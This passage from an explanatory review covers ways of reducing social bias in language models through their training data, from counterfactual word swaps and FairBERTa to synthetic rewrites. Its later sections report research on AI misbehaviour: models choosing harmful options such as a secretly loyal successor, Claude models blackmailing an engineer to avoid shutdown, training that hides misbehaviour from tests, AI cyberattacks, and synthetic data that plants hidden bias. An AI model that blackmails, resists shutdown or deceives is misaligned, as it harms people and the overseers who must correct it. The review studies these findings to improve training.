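They trained word embeddings on the altered news and Wikipedia text, then ran three tests of stereotypes such as the link between men and careers. The average stereotype effect was about 1.6 standard deviations without correction, 1.4 for the best versions that left names alone, and 0.95 when names were swapped too. Swapping names also cut the clustering that Gonen and Goldberg had found in debiased embeddings by 49 per cent on average. Changing the text therefore weakened some of the indirect associations that adjusting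 the finished vectors had missed.

The word swap has no simple equivalent for image-caption pairs, because changing "woman" to "man" in a caption without changing the picture makes the caption wrong.

### FairBERTa

Swapping words from a list can also produce grammatical mistakes. Given "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek", one rule-based program produced "he bent over to kiss him friends cheek", because "her" can correspond to either "him" or "his". In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) replaced the rules with a language model. They paid crowdworkers to rewrite 98,583 passages so that a person's gender, race or age changed, then trained the model to do the same. Given the same sentence, the trained model correctly produced "his friends cheek".

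The team used it to rewrite passages in the training text of RoBERTa, a model that fills gaps in sentences, and trained a new version called FairBERTa. The rewritten passages replaced the originals, so the amount of text stayed the same. The table compares the two models at two corpus sizes. A lower percentage means less measured bias in the first four rows, while the target in the last three is 50 per cent.

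| Measure | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, gender | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| HolisticBias, race | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| HolisticBias, age | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| Association tests with a significant result | 53.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 36.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs items about gender | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
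| CrowS-Pairs items about race | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs items about age | 50.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.2 |

Gender scores improved on both tests and with both corpora. Results for race and age were mixed, and the smaller FairBERTa did much worse than RoBERTa on the CrowS-Pairs items about age. Qian and colleagues suggest that age is harder to rewrite because people express it in many ways, such as "I was born 25 years ago". Scores for single types of bias also vary a lot by chance, as they did across the retrained Pythia models.

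FairBERTa did as well as RoBERTa on ordinary language tasks, with average scores within 0.4 points. That was encouraging because earlier methods of reducing bias had often made models perform worse. But FairBERTa is now mainly of historical interest. It fills in missing words rather than writing text, and these tests don't show how a modern chatbot would respond to the same treatment.

Qian and colleagues also found problems that better grammar can't solve. Their model turned a passage about Queen Victoria into a fluent one about a fictional King Victor. They accept such inventions in research on bias but warn against using the method where facts matter, which would include most uses of chatbots today. The rewriting also weakens every association with a group, whether or not it is a stereotype. A model that learned equally from "her pregnancy" and "his pregnancy" would be less biased by some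 measures but less accurate.

### Rewrites by larger language models

Counterfactual augmentation is still in use. The 2026 survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* lists it as a primary technique for balancing data between social groups. A large language model can now write the new examples.

*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) argues that plain swaps ignore the social context of the words they change and produce text unlike a model's pretraining data. Its method uses a large model to add context to the swapped sentences, then uses the smaller model being corrected to filter out those that appear low in quality. Finetuning the smaller model on the rest reduced its gender bias on standard tests without making it worse at predicting text.

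Nallapuneni (2025), in *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems*, used gender-swapped paraphrases from a language model to correct a classifier that had 96.7 per cent accuracy and a 7.2 per cent gender gap. The paper concludes that the method is dependable. But a classifier only sorts text, so the result is weak evidence about what a generator would write.

Both projects corrected a model for a particular purpose after pretraining. They support the idea that written examples can reduce a measured gender bias, but they don't test whether adding such examples to a pretraining corpus would change a general chatbot.

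### Adding documents about AI to pretraining

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on adding documents to pretraining, though on a different subject. The experiment tested whether a model's behaviour as an AI assistant depends on how its training data describes AI. The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown, and a model might learn from them how an AI is expected to behave.

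The team trained four language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. They changed only the material about AI:

- The unfiltered model saw ordinary web text.
- For the filtered model, a blocklist removed documents about AI and about hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000. It flagged about 9 per cent of the corpus, and the team filled the gap by repeating other documents.
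- A third model saw the unfiltered text plus documents in which AI systems behave badly.
- A fourth saw the unfiltered text plus documents in which AI systems face a temptation and behave well.

The added documents made up about 1 per cent of the training data. Other language models wrote them in many forms, including news articles, research papers and film plots. The test had 4,174 invented dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The added documents described situations similar to 2,671 of the dilemmas. The team added none for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would extend to them. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before post-training.

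| Model | Questions with similar documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped far more. A model that combined the two did about as well as one that only added good examples, so filtering gave little extra benefit once those were in the data. Tice and colleagues point out that many of the added documents show an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it, while the filtered data rarely showed an AI in such a situation. This resembles the finding that some toxic text in pretraining can make toxicity easier to correct later.

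The good examples still made a difference after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen them chose the harmful action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered model. Adding documents only in the last 1 per cent of training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. Without that instruction, the post-trained models chose the harmful action 15.2 and 13.2 per cent of the time respectively. Adding the documents lowered average scores on seven tests of ability from 49 per cent to between 45 and 47.

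The models were small and answered multiple-choice questions, and the team trained each version only once. The questions without matching documents were also about AI safety, so they test generalization only to topics fairly close to the training data. In a harder test, the added documents did not stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned after later training on narrowly unsafe material.

### From AI behaviour to stereotypes

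Tice and colleagues measured how models behave as AIs, not prejudice towards social groups, so the fall from 45 to 9 per cent does not predict how similar documents would affect stereotypes.

A filter that deletes bad examples leaves the model with fewer examples overall. C4's blocklist, for example, removed pages about lesbians. A developer could instead add ordinary pages about lesbians, which would dilute the association between lesbians and pornography and give the model more to learn from.

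Stereotypes are harder to target, though. An AI assistant is a single character, and in these tests the developer always wants it to make the same kind of choice. For nurses, the developer wants a certain ratio of women to men. An even split in the invented corpus would take 80 new captions of male nurses for every 100 existing nurse captions, and adding more would create the opposite skew. A split of 60% women and 40% men would take 50. If every occupation needed its own documents, the added text could approach the size of all the existing text about people at work.

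A much smaller amount might be enough if the model generalised. A lab could check by adding training documents about men and women in half the occupations on a list, then testing the model on the other half. If stories about male nurses also changed how the model wrote about midwives, it would be generalising rather than only correcting the occupations in the added documents.

It is also unclear whether adding such documents only at the end of training would work. That worked for AI behaviour, but when Alabdulmohsin and colleagues balanced CLIP's data, links between gender and occupation changed only gradually as the model trained on the balanced data.

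### Training on cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly which added examples generalise. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Researchers at the company trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios.

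| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with answers that discuss the ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| More of these | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

Every conversation in the first set showed an AI refusing to do almost exactly what the test tempted it to do, yet misbehaviour fell by only a third. Answers that gave reasons worked much better. The advice data matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the text, even though the user had the dilemma in those conversations and the AI only discussed it.

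The two approaches differed more on a separate audit covering a wider range of behaviour. Training on dilemmas like the test did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues saw the same pattern in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, had a blackmail rate close to zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. They warn that this kind of training is risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

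The quality of the advice mattered too. In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution together with stories about admirable AI characters. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In tests on a smaller Claude model, the improvement from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards good answers.

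In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that documents of this kind can also change what a model learns from later tuning. When they trained two models on different documents about how an AI should behave, then tuned both identically, the models could end up with different values.

None of these experiments tested social bias, but they suggest why some dialect tuning failed. Kondapally and colleagues gave Llama the right scores for tweets in two dialects but no reasons for them, and *Aligning to What?* used preference data about general helpfulness. Neither project tried material explaining why dialect is not evidence of a person's honesty or intelligence. The effects of such material might carry over to hiring or sentencing decisions if training on reasons changes stereotypes as it changed behavior in the blackmail scenario.

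Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, is less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also notes that Claude and other AI systems have recently engaged in unwanted behaviour such as cyberattacks on real people and systems.

The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues describe the best of many datasets, chosen partly because it generalised, while Lindsey describes what usually happens. Lindsey makes a general remark rather than reporting controlled experiments as they do, but he wrote seven months later, after Anthropic had adopted their methods. First attempts to correct social bias with a few well-written documents are therefore likely to work only on cases close to the examples, and should be tested for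 this limitation.

### Models trained on other models' output

Filling gaps in a dataset with text from a language model also adds that model's biases. In GPT-5.1's animal stories, for example, male animals outnumber female ones by about 36 to 1, compared with about 3 to 1 in the stories that people wrote.

Bias can then compound if later models train on the new model's output. Wyllie and colleagues described such fairness feedback loops in 2024. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) introduces the term "fairness collapse" for bias amplification in language models trained on synthetic data.

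Suppose an image generator learns from the nurse captions, with odds of 9:1 in favour of women, and guidance raises those odds to the power 1.5. The generator will draw women 96.4 per cent of the time. If a second generator trains only on those pictures and uses the same guidance, the figure rises to 99.3 per cent, even though nobody has added a stereotype at either step.

Keeping some of the original data limits the skew. If half of each new training set comes from the original captions and half from the previous model, the share of women in the training data levels off at about 94 per cent. The generated images are more skewed, at about 98.5 per cent women, because guidance applies again whenever a model generates an image.

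A rare group can disappear by chance when one model is trained on another's pictures, even if the first model reproduces the proportions in its data perfectly. If 90 per cent of its pictures of nurses show women and 10 per cent show men, a random set of ten has a 35 per cent chance of including no men, and a model trained only on that set would have no examples of male nurses. The risk falls quickly as the number of pictures grows, but it remains for the rarest combinations of group and occupation.

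A feedback loop can also spread a correction. If the first model writes about male and female nurses equally often, its output will pass that balance on to the next model. Before training on synthetic text, a developer can count who appears in it and in what roles, then discard or rewrite examples until the ratios meet the target. Synthetic text is easier to balance than scraped text because the developer can generate more of whatever is missing.

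### Bias that the text doesn't mention

Counting can detect a bias only if it appears in the text. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* that harmless-looking synthetic text can give open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a social bias that does not appear in the text.

A developer therefore can't establish that synthetic data is unbiased by reading it or running it through a blocklist or toxicity classifier, because these methods rely on the documents' content. They also need to know which model wrote the data and how biased that model is. Even with a trusted source, the safest check is to train a model on the data and compare its bias with that of an otherwise identical model trained without the data.
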